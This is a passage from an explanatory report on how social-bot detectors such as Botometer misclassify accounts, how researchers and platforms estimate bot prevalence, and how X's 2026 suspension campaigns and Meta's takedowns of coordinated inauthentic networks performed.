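The labels used to train these tools are a weak point. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022), the public training collection held 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 "humans" in 2019. The largest group of "bots" were spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who caught them with decoy accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them. A tool trained on such examples learns partly to recognise spam, so its score mixes the proxy class with the target class. Other labels came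 from people who judged accounts by their profiles, and experiments have found that people are more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

### Politicians and self-declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. Their five datasets contained 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots, most of them self-declared, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. They requested a score for all 4,134 accounts every day from March to June 2019.

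Botometer separated the US politicians from the self-declared bots well, with an AUC of 0.93. For German politicians and German bots the AUC was 0.76, though that rests on only 27 bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, a common estimate for Twitter, and applied the strict cut-off of 0.76. Across all five datasets, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When they paired the German politicians with the self-declared bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. So many flagged accounts were human partly because bots are a minority, as in the worked example of the first section, but the tool also did much worse outside English.

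The high scores were detection errors. The researchers checked by hand the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found only one who used any automation, a member whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter. Most of the others had not tweeted for a while.

Scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots, 22% of the German bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American politicians crossed the cut-off at least once. Some change is natural because Botometer computed its features from an account's recent posts. But a researcher who counted bots one week could get a different set of accounts the next, and few studies reported the date of their count.

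Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version, which is now old. The fourth, released in 2020, performed better, but they thought the limited training data in other languages and the unstable scores were still problems.

### The word "earthquake"

Meanwhile other groups were reporting detectors, many of them neural networks, that were almost never wrong on benchmark datasets, which are collections of labelled accounts that researchers share to compare tools. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined how much of that performance a trivial rule could match. They trained decision trees that classify an account using at most four questions.

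On one of the most popular benchmarks, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy, about two points behind a deep neural network. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found people by searching for that word. On another benchmark, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points behind the best model. Its creators had automatically labelled every verified account "human". On a third, much of the accuracy came from the account's creation date, probably because spam accounts rarely last long and those in the dataset were nearly all new when researchers caught them.

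Hays and colleagues also tested whether models trained on one dataset work on others. They trained random forests on each dataset and tried them on the rest, mostly with results no better than guessing. Training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out helped little. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. It was 55%, 53% and 52% on three of the datasets left out, and 77% to 84% on three others, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

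These transfer tests used only four features, such as follower and tweet counts, because few datasets had more in common. So they are better evidence about the datasets than about a tool with 1,000 features. But the full Botometer had similar trouble. In a 2018 test that Ferrara summarises, Juan Echeverría and colleagues ran its second version on bots from many sources. It flagged more than 90% of most kinds of spam bot and fake follower, but under 3% of a collection of 500,000 bots of a type new to it. In a 2022 retest, a newer version did better, but its accuracy still fell on unfamiliar data.

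Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They have a stake in the matter, since they include the collector of the earthquake benchmark and two of Botometer's makers. They call the comparison unfair because a rule fitted to one dataset will naturally look good there next to a tool meant for any account. They also argue that no one can collect an unbiased sample of bots. One operator usually runs many bots with the same quirks, and other operators stay hidden, so every dataset reflects whichever networks somebody happened to catch. This is a good explanation of why the datasets are narrow, but it doesn't make the benchmark scores more informative. Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection "is nowhere near to being a solved problem".

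### People who post like machines, and machines that don't

Detectors can mistake fans of South Korean pop groups for bots. When a group releases a song, its fans agree on a phrase and an hour, and thousands of them post the phrase repeatedly to push it onto the list of trending topics. Many use a singer's photograph as their profile picture, follow mostly other fans, and repost far more than they write. Spam bots do all of this too. Researchers at the University of Oxford once used 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation, and a keen fan can pass that in an hour or two. Detectors that look for groups of accounts acting alike don't solve the problem, because the fans really are acting together.

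Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of the argument over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers checked 500 random accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of these accounts, many of which belonged to people who just tweeted a lot.

Automated accounts have become more like human ones. In 2022 Ferrara noted that bots were already using language models to write posts and pausing at night to imitate sleep. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues wrote that AI-powered bots evade current detection models, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 that Botometer's makers helped to write. Tools that rely partly on wording and timing would be expected to miss such bots, because a current language model can produce any mixture of verbs and adjectives a person might use. All the detection rates above come from bots that predate such models, so they probably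 overstate how well the tools detect bots in 2026.

Language also remains a weakness. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FATe of Bots*, surveyed 51 papers that presented detectors between 2015 and 2024. About 94% of the detectors had learned from Twitter data, and 84% mainly from posts in English. The researchers then tested BotBuster, a detector updated in 2025 to handle many languages, on nine labelled datasets. It misclassified 1.3% of users who wrote mainly in English and 3.1% of the others.

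That gap is less reliable than it looks. Two of the nine datasets account for most of it, and the paper gives identical accuracy figures for both, which may be a copying error. Across the other seven, the difference is about 0.6 percentage points. Hays and colleagues had also faulted several of the datasets, so the high accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary accounts. Ng and colleagues argue that detectors may misjudge hobbyists, and people in places where families share a device or use social media mainly to sell things. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

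### Counting Twitter's bots in 2022

In 2022 Elon Musk tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy Twitter, saying that its share of bots was much higher than the company's estimate of under 5%. Academic estimates seemed to support him. The best known came from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), a study by Botometer's makers. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) used a lighter version of Botometer to score every account that posted in a single day. *BotPercent* (2023) looked at users who liked, reposted or commented on two polls Musk ran after taking over, on whether to reinstate Donald Trump's account and whether Musk should step down.

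| Source | Accounts it covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's financial filings | Daily users to whom it could show advertisements | False or spam accounts | Under 5% |
| *Online Human-Bot Interactions* | Active accounts that post in English | Accounts above a chosen bot score | 9–15% |
| *Just Another Day on Twitter* | 40 million accounts active in one day | Accounts with a score above 0.5 | Nearly 20% |
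| *BotPercent* | Users who engaged with Musk's two polls | Accounts its model took for bots | 8–14% |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Twitter was estimating something close to the target class, while the researchers were estimating the proxy class. The researchers would count an automated account that posts tide tables but not forty false identities run by a paid person, and Twitter would do the opposite. Twitter's count also included people who only read, whereas a count of accounts that posted leaves them out, so bots make up a larger share of it. All four figures could therefore have been right at once. Some researchers have confused the two classes. Hays and colleagues describe Twitter's figure as a share of bots, and Ferrara averaged studies that mostly counted bots to conclude that about 12.5% of accounts engaged in spam.

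The rest is measurement error, which can be large even for a decent detector. Suppose that a share $p$ of accounts are bots and that the tool flags a share $s$ of the bots and a share $f$ of the humans. It then flags a share

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

of all accounts, so the true share is

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

On hand-labelled accounts, the 2017 study's detector missed 11% of bots and wrongly flagged 15% of humans, so $s$ is 0.89 and $f$ is 0.15. If those rates held for Twitter as a whole, the detector would flag 15% of accounts even if there were no bots. If it flagged 20%, the true share of bots would be about 7%. But if it wrongly flagged only 10% of humans, the true share would be about 13%. Nobody outside Twitter knew $f$ for ordinary accounts well enough to choose between these estimates.

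The 2017 study got its range in a similar way. The 9% came from a detector trained only on spammers caught by decoys, and the 15% from one trained on hand-labelled accounts, which included subtler bots. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the method is circular, because the best cut-off depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil scored the parties' followers with the same cut-off of 0.76 and got 51.8%, or 67% with the more usual 0.5. The followers can hardly have changed that much in 20 months, so the difference probably came from the tool.

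The outside estimates weren't enough to refute Twitter's 5% figure, but that doesn't show the figure was correct. *Just Another Day on Twitter* makes the same point, saying that a fair count would need complete access to the company's internal data.

### What the critics found by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil also read 109 of the flagged accounts, evenly spaced through the list of German party followers above the cut-off, and concluded that none was a bot in any meaningful sense. More than a fifth had tweeted exactly once, which the researchers found was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum. Six had let a mobile game post their results.

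Gallwitz and Kreil drew their second sample from data shared by Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines. Botometer had scored 197,971 of some 5 million accounts above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these, 11 of which no longer existed. Among the other 121, they counted 116 people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a trauma surgeon, several paediatricians and a Wisconsin farming newspaper. The other five used some automation, for example to share job advertisements in science. They found no automated account in either sample that posed as a person to manipulate opinion, and concluded that Botometer-based studies of social bots had "just investigated false positives and artifacts".

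Their sample does not rule out malicious bots among the flagged vaccine accounts. If 2.5% of those accounts, or nearly 5,000, had been malicious bots, a sample of 121 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. The 11 missing accounts matter too, because Twitter suspends malicious bots, so a check made three or more years later covers mostly the accounts that survived. In a 2019 study of the US midterm elections, which Ferrara summarises, Botometer could not score 35,029 accounts, and Twitter had suspended 99.4% of those.

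Cresci and colleagues also object to the definition of a bot. They call any account that is wholly or partly automated a social bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil require it to deceive people on someone's behalf. Under the broader definition, a politician's linked Facebook page or a game that posts scores could make an account count as a bot. But even if all five automated accounts in the vaccine sample count as bots, about 96% of the accounts that Botometer flagged there were not bots.

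Their better argument is that Gallwitz and Kreil called a whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one tool, mostly in one kind of study. Other researchers look for groups of accounts instead of scoring single ones, and some of their findings led platforms to remove malicious accounts or matched removals that platforms made independently. Ferrara's 2017 study of a disinformation campaign in the French presidential election offers a small check of this sort, since 13 of the 15 top-ranked accounts it classified as bots later disappeared or were restricted. This suggests those 13 accounts broke Twitter's rules, but not necessarily that software ran them.

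Both sides of the dispute advise researchers to check a sample of flagged accounts by hand before reporting a number. The critics have a strong case against the common method of scoring many accounts and counting those above 0.5 as bots. Errors from this method need not ruin a study's conclusion, though. Dunn and colleagues found that bots played a limited part in spreading criticism of vaccines, and if most of the accounts they counted as bots were people, bots played an even smaller part.

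### The detectors platforms run themselves

These error rates don't apply to the detectors that platforms run privately, such as those behind X's 2026 suspensions. Outside researchers worked from public profiles and posts. A platform can also see the network address and device behind each login, the phone number on the account, and whether a post was made through the app or website or through the interface that programs use. With these records, it could easily clear many of the people Botometer misjudged, such as an inactive politician who logs in from the same phone every week.

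Bot operators also imitate the signals that only platforms can see. Ferrara describes services that route traffic through home internet connections, and Cresci and colleagues describe operators who run accounts directly, with disposable phone numbers. The platforms probably still do better than the academic tools, but the studies can't show by how much.

Platforms keep their bot-detection systems secret, and Hays and colleagues point out that they may have reasons to misstate how many bots they have. User reports are a poor substitute for data. Ng and colleagues searched the discussion site Reddit for people who said that Instagram, Facebook or Twitter had mistaken them for a bot, and found 41 relevant reports in 60 threads. Seventeen people had lost access or could not log in properly. Of the nine who mentioned an appeal, five had found no way to make one and four had received no answer.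 The search covered only complaints, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen, and people whose appeals succeed have little reason to post about them.

Outsiders are less able to check for automated accounts now than in 2022. X ended free access to its data in 2023, so researchers lost the data on new bots that they would need to retrain their tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have opened programmes to do so. According to Cresci and colleagues, these programmes offer far less data than researchers used to have.

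## X's 2026 campaign against automated accounts

In 2026 X used login and device records, which outside researchers never see, to act against automated accounts. Nikita Bier, its head of product until August, announced much of the campaign in his posts, often with figures. Those figures, complaints from people who lost their accounts, and X's answers to the UK Parliament make up most of the public evidence on how the campaign went.

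### Two separate breaches

The rules come from X's *Authenticity* policy (2025), which treats "unauthorized automation" and "fake personas" as separate breaches. Someone breaks the automation rule by running an account with software in a way that X's Developer Policy does not allow, even if the account misleads nobody. Someone breaks the persona rule by using a manufactured identity, such as one with a stolen or AI-generated profile photo, to deceive people or disrupt the platform. The persona rule applies whether software or a person runs the account.

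The political operative who types messages under forty invented names therefore breaks only the persona rule, while a hobbyist whose script logs in to the website every morning to post tide tables breaks only the automation rule. The hobbyist would break neither rule by following the Developer Policy and posting the tables through X's official API, which X provides for other people's programs. X has an "Automated" label for such accounts. One of its examples of a permitted use is a set of accounts that report when objects in space pass over particular cities, which hardly anyone would do by hand.

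The persona rule describes the target class almost directly, while the automation rule describes a proxy class that X can detect more easily. Another rule lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes, including pseudonymous hobby accounts, but not use several of them to push the same post. Penalties range from a temporary lock, which the user can lift by giving a phone number or solving a puzzle, to permanent suspension. Users can appeal if they think X made a mistake.

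### "Tapping on the screen"

In February 2026 Bier described much broader enforcement. "If a human is not tapping on the screen", he wrote, X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, "even if you're just experimenting". The trade site Social Media Today reported that he had been fighting cryptocurrency scams and projects that reward supporters for posting. He advised people to wait before connecting AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, because X would need time to support the legitimate ones properly. Anyone with a critical need could use the official API.

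Bier may have meant the phrase loosely, since plenty of people use X with a mouse. As a rule, though, tapping is a poor test for deception, because someone paid to type deceptive posts would pass it, while someone who has an agent summarise their feed each evening would fail it without deceiving anyone. The threat also covers associated accounts, so a student who tries out a script on a spare account could lose their main one too.

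X also restricted what authorised bots may do. Wifredo Fernández, of X's government affairs team, told British MPs in March that developers could no longer program automated replies unless someone had mentioned their account, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This rule is much better aimed than the one about tapping because it takes some account of consent. An automated reply is closer to spam when the recipient has not mentioned the bot. However, the rule binds only developers who use the API. Spammers can instead have software operate the ordinary app or website, so X still has to detect such software.

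### Twelve hours in March

Around 12 March, people in Japan and elsewhere began to report that X had suspended them for inauthentic behaviour. Some said they had only liked posts, reposted or browsed. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026), a post on a Japanese developer's blog, relayed Bier's explanation that a new spam filter had wrongly classified some accounts for about 12 hours. Bier said X had restored 99% of them.

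These were detection errors, and X corrected most of them quickly. But without a total, the 99% figure doesn't show how many people stayed locked out. If the filter caught 10,000 accounts by mistake, 100 remained suspended, and if it caught a million, 10,000 did. The percentage presumably also leaves out any mistakes X had not yet recognised.

People who stayed locked out could not open a new account to get around the suspension without breaching X's policy, and X may suspend any other account it believes the same person runs. Someone suspended by mistake who does the most natural thing and opens a new account has therefore broken a rule, and a detector that flags that account would be correct.

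### The April purge and the silent accounts

The next wave began around 3 April. On 9 April Bier wrote that X was finding and suspending 208 bots a minute and that the number was growing. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) connected the purge to reply spam in Japan. Bier had said in late March that Japan received more reply spam than any other country and that foreign groups were targeting the country to make money.

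At 208 a minute, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts a day. Even if 99% of those suspensions were correct, about 3,000 people a day would lose an account by mistake.

WIRED's *X’s Big Bot Purge Wiped Out a Lot of People’s Secret Porn Feeds* describes several people who lost accounts in the campaign. Justin Diego, who covers celebrity news for 617,000 followers on YouTube and Instagram, opened a secret X account in 2024 to keep track of adult performers. He liked and bookmarked their posts but never posted anything. X suspended the account in April. Tom Zohar, an actor in San Diego, lost years of saved material, and the WIRED reporter lost an account that dated from 2021. X did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment, so the number of such cases is unknown.

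A detector has little evidence for judging an account like Diego's, which contains no writing. The account probably has few followers and an empty profile, since its owner wants to keep it secret, and its only visible activity is liking and following. Businesses that sell likes and followers need accounts that do only this. Other operators register accounts in bulk and leave them idle until they have a use for them. WIRED thought X had probably mistaken the secret accounts for spam meant to inflate engagement.

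Platforms have good reason to look for idle accounts. Emily Thornberry, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing, described dormant accounts in Romania and Moldova that had "suddenly sprung into life" overnight because of an election or some other issue. X may act too late if it waits until such accounts start posting, but acting earlier means judging them while they are silent, when they look most like the accounts of people who only read.

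X could clear some of these people using its login and device records, for instance by linking a silent account to a well-established public one on the same phone. But people who keep a secret account often try to keep the two separate by using a different email address or a private browser window, which hides the records that would have cleared them.

People ran these accounts, and X allows pseudonymous side accounts, so the suspensions were detection errors. The collateral damage is easy to underestimate because a silent account has no audience to notice its absence, and its owner may not want to complain publicly about losing a pornography collection.

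### Chatbot replies and the spammer with forty methods

In July X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Bier posted live about the operation for a day, and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected his posts. Most of the accounts posted bland commentary about artificial intelligence to try to build an audience and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies. Bier called the operators "plain old grifters" and said 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive.

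Bier also argued that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" runs against X's purpose, which he described as providing "an authentic pulse on humanity". If the purpose of X is for people to hear from other people, an automated reply that passes for a person's is harmful even when it is polite. On that view, the 42,000 accounts belonged to the target class as well as the proxy class, so removing them was not a proxy error. The argument doesn't apply to automated tide tables, which nobody mistakes for conversation. It also doesn't cover people who paste in a chatbot's replies by hand, although those replies are no better for readers.

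X sometimes hides replies instead of suspending the accounts that post them. *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a post by the investor and essayist Paul Graham on which X had hidden 34 of the 59 replies as possible spam. Bier looked into it and said that 95% of the hidden replies came from bots that used language models, which would mean people wrote about two of them. He thought Graham was an easy target because models imitate his style so well. Wrongly hiding a person's reply does much less harm than wrongly suspending their account, so X can reasonably hide replies on weaker evidence.

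Spammers adapted quickly. One operator, who kept posting "This guy is a great trader", had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Others had lately been using X's chatbot, Grok, to write their replies, and X had blocked that too. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, whereas Twitter would have let the same problem go on for months.

Forty changes in six months is one every four or five days. If each method had worked for only 12 to 18 hours, the spam would have run for 20 to 30 of about 180 days. X's responses were probably slower earlier on, so the true total is likely higher. The spam must have been worth the effort of leaving the proxy class (the "cost" in strategic classification), or the operator would have stopped. Someone like Diego was much less able to adapt because he had no idea that silently liking posts looked suspicious.

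The purge seems to have worked better against large reply schemes. According to Ngugi, accounts that posted generic replies to earn cryptocurrency tokens became much less active after July. One company, Cookie DAO, whose token lost much of its value, shut its platform, and another, Kaito, moved from tokens to conventional influencer marketing. Such schemes need too many replies at too low a price to switch to typists. Action against the companies that pay for replies would affect typists as well as bots.

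At least one person got an account back during the July operation. the_defi_dad told Bier that X had flagged the account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after a request for review. This is one report from someone who could post again, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeeded.

### A bot farm in August and merchandise traders in September

Bier announced on 5 August that he was stepping down and would stay on as an adviser (Engadget, *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*, 2026). The suspensions continued, and later that month X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI data centres, complaining that the centres raised household electricity bills and strained the grid. X acknowledged that the debate was legitimate but objected to the attempt to manipulate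 it.

TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no further detail on who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. Those accounts may have been held in reserve for later campaigns, or the farm may have been an ordinary spam business with one political customer. The influence operation would include 200,000 accounts under the first explanation and 200 under the second.

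*Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生* (Funaki, 2026), a post on a Japanese site about apps, reported another wave of suspensions in Japan, which began suddenly at about 8:30 on the morning of 3 September. Most were for inauthentic behaviour, and many reports seemed to come from accounts that people use to swap merchandise. X made no statement, and Funaki suggested that it might have updated its spam detection.

Merchandise traders' habits resemble several kinds of banned conduct on X. A fan with a spare badge posts what they have and what they want, repeats nearly the same message until someone answers, adds hashtags so that strangers can find it, and may delete the post after the swap. X bans near-identical posts, heavy use of unrelated hashtags, and repeatedly posting and deleting the same content. If this is why X suspended them, its detector may have correctly identified the repetition, and the error would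 lie in using repetition as a proxy for automation. X later lifted some of the suspensions, apparently without the users having to appeal.

### The liveness check

In October, X introduced a liveness check that lets people it suspects of being bots prove otherwise. X sends the check to accounts whose activity looks automated, according to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). The user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also planned to add the option of waving a hand in front of the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026) reported that flagged accounts must complete the check.

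*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as a set of techniques for deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is present at the sensor. For example, the system has to tell a live face from a photograph of one. It doesn't need to know whose face it is, so X can in principle run the check without learning the user's name.

With this check, X presumes that a suspected account is automated unless its holder shows otherwise, which most people can do in a few seconds. If the check had existed in April, Diego could have kept his account by looking at his phone. The check is especially useful for silent accounts because it gives X new evidence where the existing evidence could not distinguish people from idle bots.

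Some people will be unable to pass. Someone who uses X on an old desktop computer may have neither a camera nor a fingerprint reader, and a blind user or one with a severe tremor may struggle to film a usable video. The harmless tide-table bot may fail if its owner is away when the request comes. Others could pass but will refuse. The owner of a secret account for pornography, or a dissident who posts under a false name, has an obvious reason not to send X a video of their face. Face ID reveals much less, because the phone compares the face itself and sends the app only the result. Waving a hand would also avoid showing a face. How much privacy users give up therefore depends a good deal on which options their devices support.

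The check is weaker against people who want to cheat. It shows only that a person was present at one moment, and the owner can switch the software back on afterwards. One person can also pass the check for many accounts. If X checked all of an operator's 10,000 accounts and each check took a worker 30 seconds, the work would take about 83 hours. At three dollars an hour, that would cost 250 dollars, or two and a half cents per account. Repeating the checks or limiting how many accounts can be verified on one device would raise the price. Even then, the checks would not stop the operative with forty invented names, who can pass each one in person.

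### What the suspension figures count

In March 2026, Fernández told the UK Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee on X's behalf that the company had suspended 800 million accounts for platform manipulation and spam in 2024, according to Engadget's *X says it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024*. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter to another committee dated 24 April, gave lower figures for two successive years.

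| Where X gave the figure | Period | What X counted | Accounts | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral evidence, March 2026 | 12 months in 2024 | Platform manipulation and spam | 800 million | about 1,520 |
| Letter, April 2026 | October 2023 to September 2024 | "Platform Manipulation and Spam" | 465.9 million | about 880 |
| Letter, April 2026 | October 2024 to September 2025 | "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" | 282.6 million | about 540 |
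| Bier's post, 9 April 2026 | That week | Bots | no total | 208 |
| Election statement, October 2026 | not stated | Alleged influence operations tied to Iran, China and Russia | 13,000 | not applicable |

The 800 million suspensions that Fernández gave orally for 2024 don't match the figures in his letter. The letter's two yearly totals cover all of 2024 and add up to 748.5 million, so even if every one of those suspensions had happened in 2024, the number would be about 50 million short. If the suspensions were spread evenly within each year, 2024 would account for about 420 million. Either the oral figure covered more kinds of enforcement, or Fernández gave a rough total for a longer period. He did not mention the 800 million in the letter. He had also told MPs that X suspended several hundred million accounts late in 2025, some or all of which would fall after the letter's second year.

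The drop from 465.9 million to 282.6 million doesn't show that spam fell, because the two categories have different names and may cover different things. X's 2025 policy lists multiple accounts and coordination separately from content spam and engagement spam. If the 282.6 million total leaves out multiple accounts and coordination, X could have suspended as many spam accounts as before.

Bier's figure of 208 a minute is also puzzling, because it was the main number given for a purge but is well under half the previous year's average rate. The annual totals probably include many accounts that X stops soon after they are registered in bulk, while Bier was counting established accounts. Sources also disagree about when X removed 1.7 million bots. WIRED says October 2025, while Ngugi reports X as saying it has removed more than 1.7 million since January 2026. At Bier's April rate, X would have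 passed 1.7 million in under six days, so WIRED's version seems more likely.

None of the annual totals counts foreign influence operations separately, although Engadget presented the 800 million as suspensions to combat state-backed campaigns, with Russia behind most of the accounts, followed by China and Iran. That is hard to reconcile with Bier's claim that 99.99% of spam has an economic motive. The country ranking probably applied only to state campaigns, which are a tiny part of the total. Fernández's letter has a separate figure for "Misleading and Deceptive Identities", a category closer to the persona rule, and that figure was only 1.3 million in the first year.

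The best figure for influence operations came in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reported that the accounts used fake identities to post and amplify material about candidates across the political spectrum. X found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" but did not say how many belonged to each country. The 13,000 accounts are about one for every 22,000 in the letter's second total, and at the April rate X would have suspended that many bots in about an hour. They can't include the whole bot farm from August, so X either left the farm out or counted only the part that posted about politics.

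At the March hearing, Thornberry raised the case of 1,300 accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists and had drawn 224 million views on X. They stopped posting when Iran's internet went down in the summer of 2025 and again in January 2026, which revealed that their operators were in Iran. Fernández said that X had acted on a number of the accounts after its own detection and outside reports, but he did not have the figure. Each account had averaged about 170,000 views, so removing one probably did far more good than removing thousands of idle bots. The evidence from the outages also did not depend on whether the accounts were automated, since an internet shutdown stops both people and software from posting.

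### X's case for strictness, and the missing error rates

X has good reasons to act before it is certain that an account is automated. Another Social Media Today report describes Bier's warning that AI will make bots harder and harder to detect, and that all platforms need to prepare before a surge of them overwhelms human activity. WIRED quotes him as saying that "nearly half of the product team" had moved to work on spam. If a platform is lenient, readers who can't tell whether a person wrote a reply may also stop trusting the replies that people did write. X acknowledged the trade-off as early as April 2024, when it announced an earlier purge and said that it aimed for accuracy but was "casting a wide net". Social Media Today's *So who were the big losers in X’s latest bot purge?* (2024) reproduced the post.

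Fernández's letter describes how X decides how broadly to enforce its rules. X's detection systems, which include large language models, give each case a confidence score. X acts automatically on high scores and sends lower ones to human reviewers. It sets its precision target, the share of actions that must be correct, by weighing the rate of false positives against how easily it can reverse a decision and how serious it would be to miss a real violation. This approach is close to the break-even ratio in the first section's worked example. It is sensible because a mistake that X corrects in 12 hours does less harm than a permanent one, so X can tolerate more of them.

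Fernández did not give the numbers needed to judge whether the reasoning holds up in practice. He wrote that X tracks its false positive rate, its appeal rate and the rate at which it overturns decisions on appeal, but his letter includes none of these figures. The nearest substitutes are Bier's 99% for March and 95% for Graham's replies, each of which covers one episode. At the hearing, Fernández declined to describe X's detection methods in detail because that could give bad actors "playbooks" for evading them. That is a fair reason to keep the signals secret, but a poor one for withholding an overall error rate, which would barely help spammers avoid detection.

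Appeal figures alone would still understate the mistakes. If X wrongly suspended 3,000 of 100,000 accounts, and one in ten of those 3,000 owners appealed and won, X would overturn 300 suspensions, or 0.3%, when the true error rate was 3%. Owners of silent accounts are probably among the least likely to appeal, so the gap could be widest for them. A better measure would be to have people check a random sample of suspended accounts, as researchers on both sides of the argument over Botometer recommend. According to Fernández, X already has reviewers check samples item by item before it launches a new automated system. If X repeated the check after launch and published both sets of results, outsiders would have the error rate.

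## Meta's takedowns of coordinated networks and its mass account bans

X publishes little about how it enforces its rule against fake personas, apart from occasional totals, such as the 13,000 influence accounts it removed in October 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on similar work since 2017. Its investigators study one network at a time and look for the deception itself. Its automated systems disable far more accounts, usually because of a post or a pattern of activity. Since 2025, many people have complained that Meta banned them by mistake.

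### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) for the activity it targeted. The early definition, quoted by InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, covered groups of pages or people who work together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". A trade union that asks its members to post on the same day does not meet the definition, because it misleads nobody.

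The definition doesn't depend on what the accounts post, and neither does Spamhaus's definition of spam. Gleicher (2018), who ran Facebook's cybersecurity policy, explained in a video what the term means and how it differs from "fake news". A network that spreads accurate articles through invented people breaks the rule, but a person can spread nonsense under their own name without breaking it.

Investigators therefore need evidence of common control and of false identity. Accounts may share devices, payment methods or web domains, and a "local news" page may turn out to have administrators in another country. It is usually hardest to establish who gives the orders, and doing so may depend on finding a contractor that two campaigns both paid. Each sign has innocent explanations, since an advertising agency runs dozens of clients' pages from one office and a dissident may need a false name.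 But few innocent groups combine hidden shared infrastructure with invented members and a concealed organiser.

### A network that ran opinion polls

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a network of 69 Facebook accounts, 58 pages, three groups and 14 Instagram accounts that targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. Its operators ran opinion surveys with leading questions and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. In Moldova they posed as a nonexistent research institute. In the United States they placed a flattering article about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on a site that publishes articles for money. They also paid to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him, and surveyed Americans about whether they viewed him positively.

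Meta attributed the network to a Russian public relations firm and to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. Evidence also links ANO Dialog to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that uses fake websites. The US Department of Justice had already traced some of Doppelganger's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had hired the same contractor and sent readers through similar chains of redirects. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Slovakia, had separately exposed the invented institute.

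Meta did not publish the records that tied these 144 accounts, pages and groups to ANO Dialog, so outsiders cannot fully verify the attribution. However, it shares technical traces of the networks it removes so that other companies and researchers can look for the same operators elsewhere.

### How large the takedowns are, and how Meta reports them

The August report gives figures for each network. Six of them show the range.

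| Where the network came from | Facebook accounts | Pages and groups | Instagram accounts | Total | Accounts following its pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (Social Design Agency, a firm tied to Doppelganger) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 | 1,300 |
| France and Spain | 8 | 24 | 6 | 38 | 184,200 |
| Iran | 23 | 14 | 11 | 48 | 12,800 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog, aimed at Armenia) | 25 | 13 | 13 | 51 | 9,600 |
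| Russia (ANO Dialog, the survey network) | 69 | 61 | 14 | 144 | 8,000 |
| Israel (a firm for hire) | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 1,263 | 32,500 |

The median is about 50, and the six total 1,565. The number of accounts and pages is a poor guide to reach. The French and Spanish network, which Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians, had 38 accounts and pages but by far the largest page following. Similarly, Gleicher (2018) reported in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* that an early Facebook takedown removed 141 accounts and pages with about 1.25 million followers.

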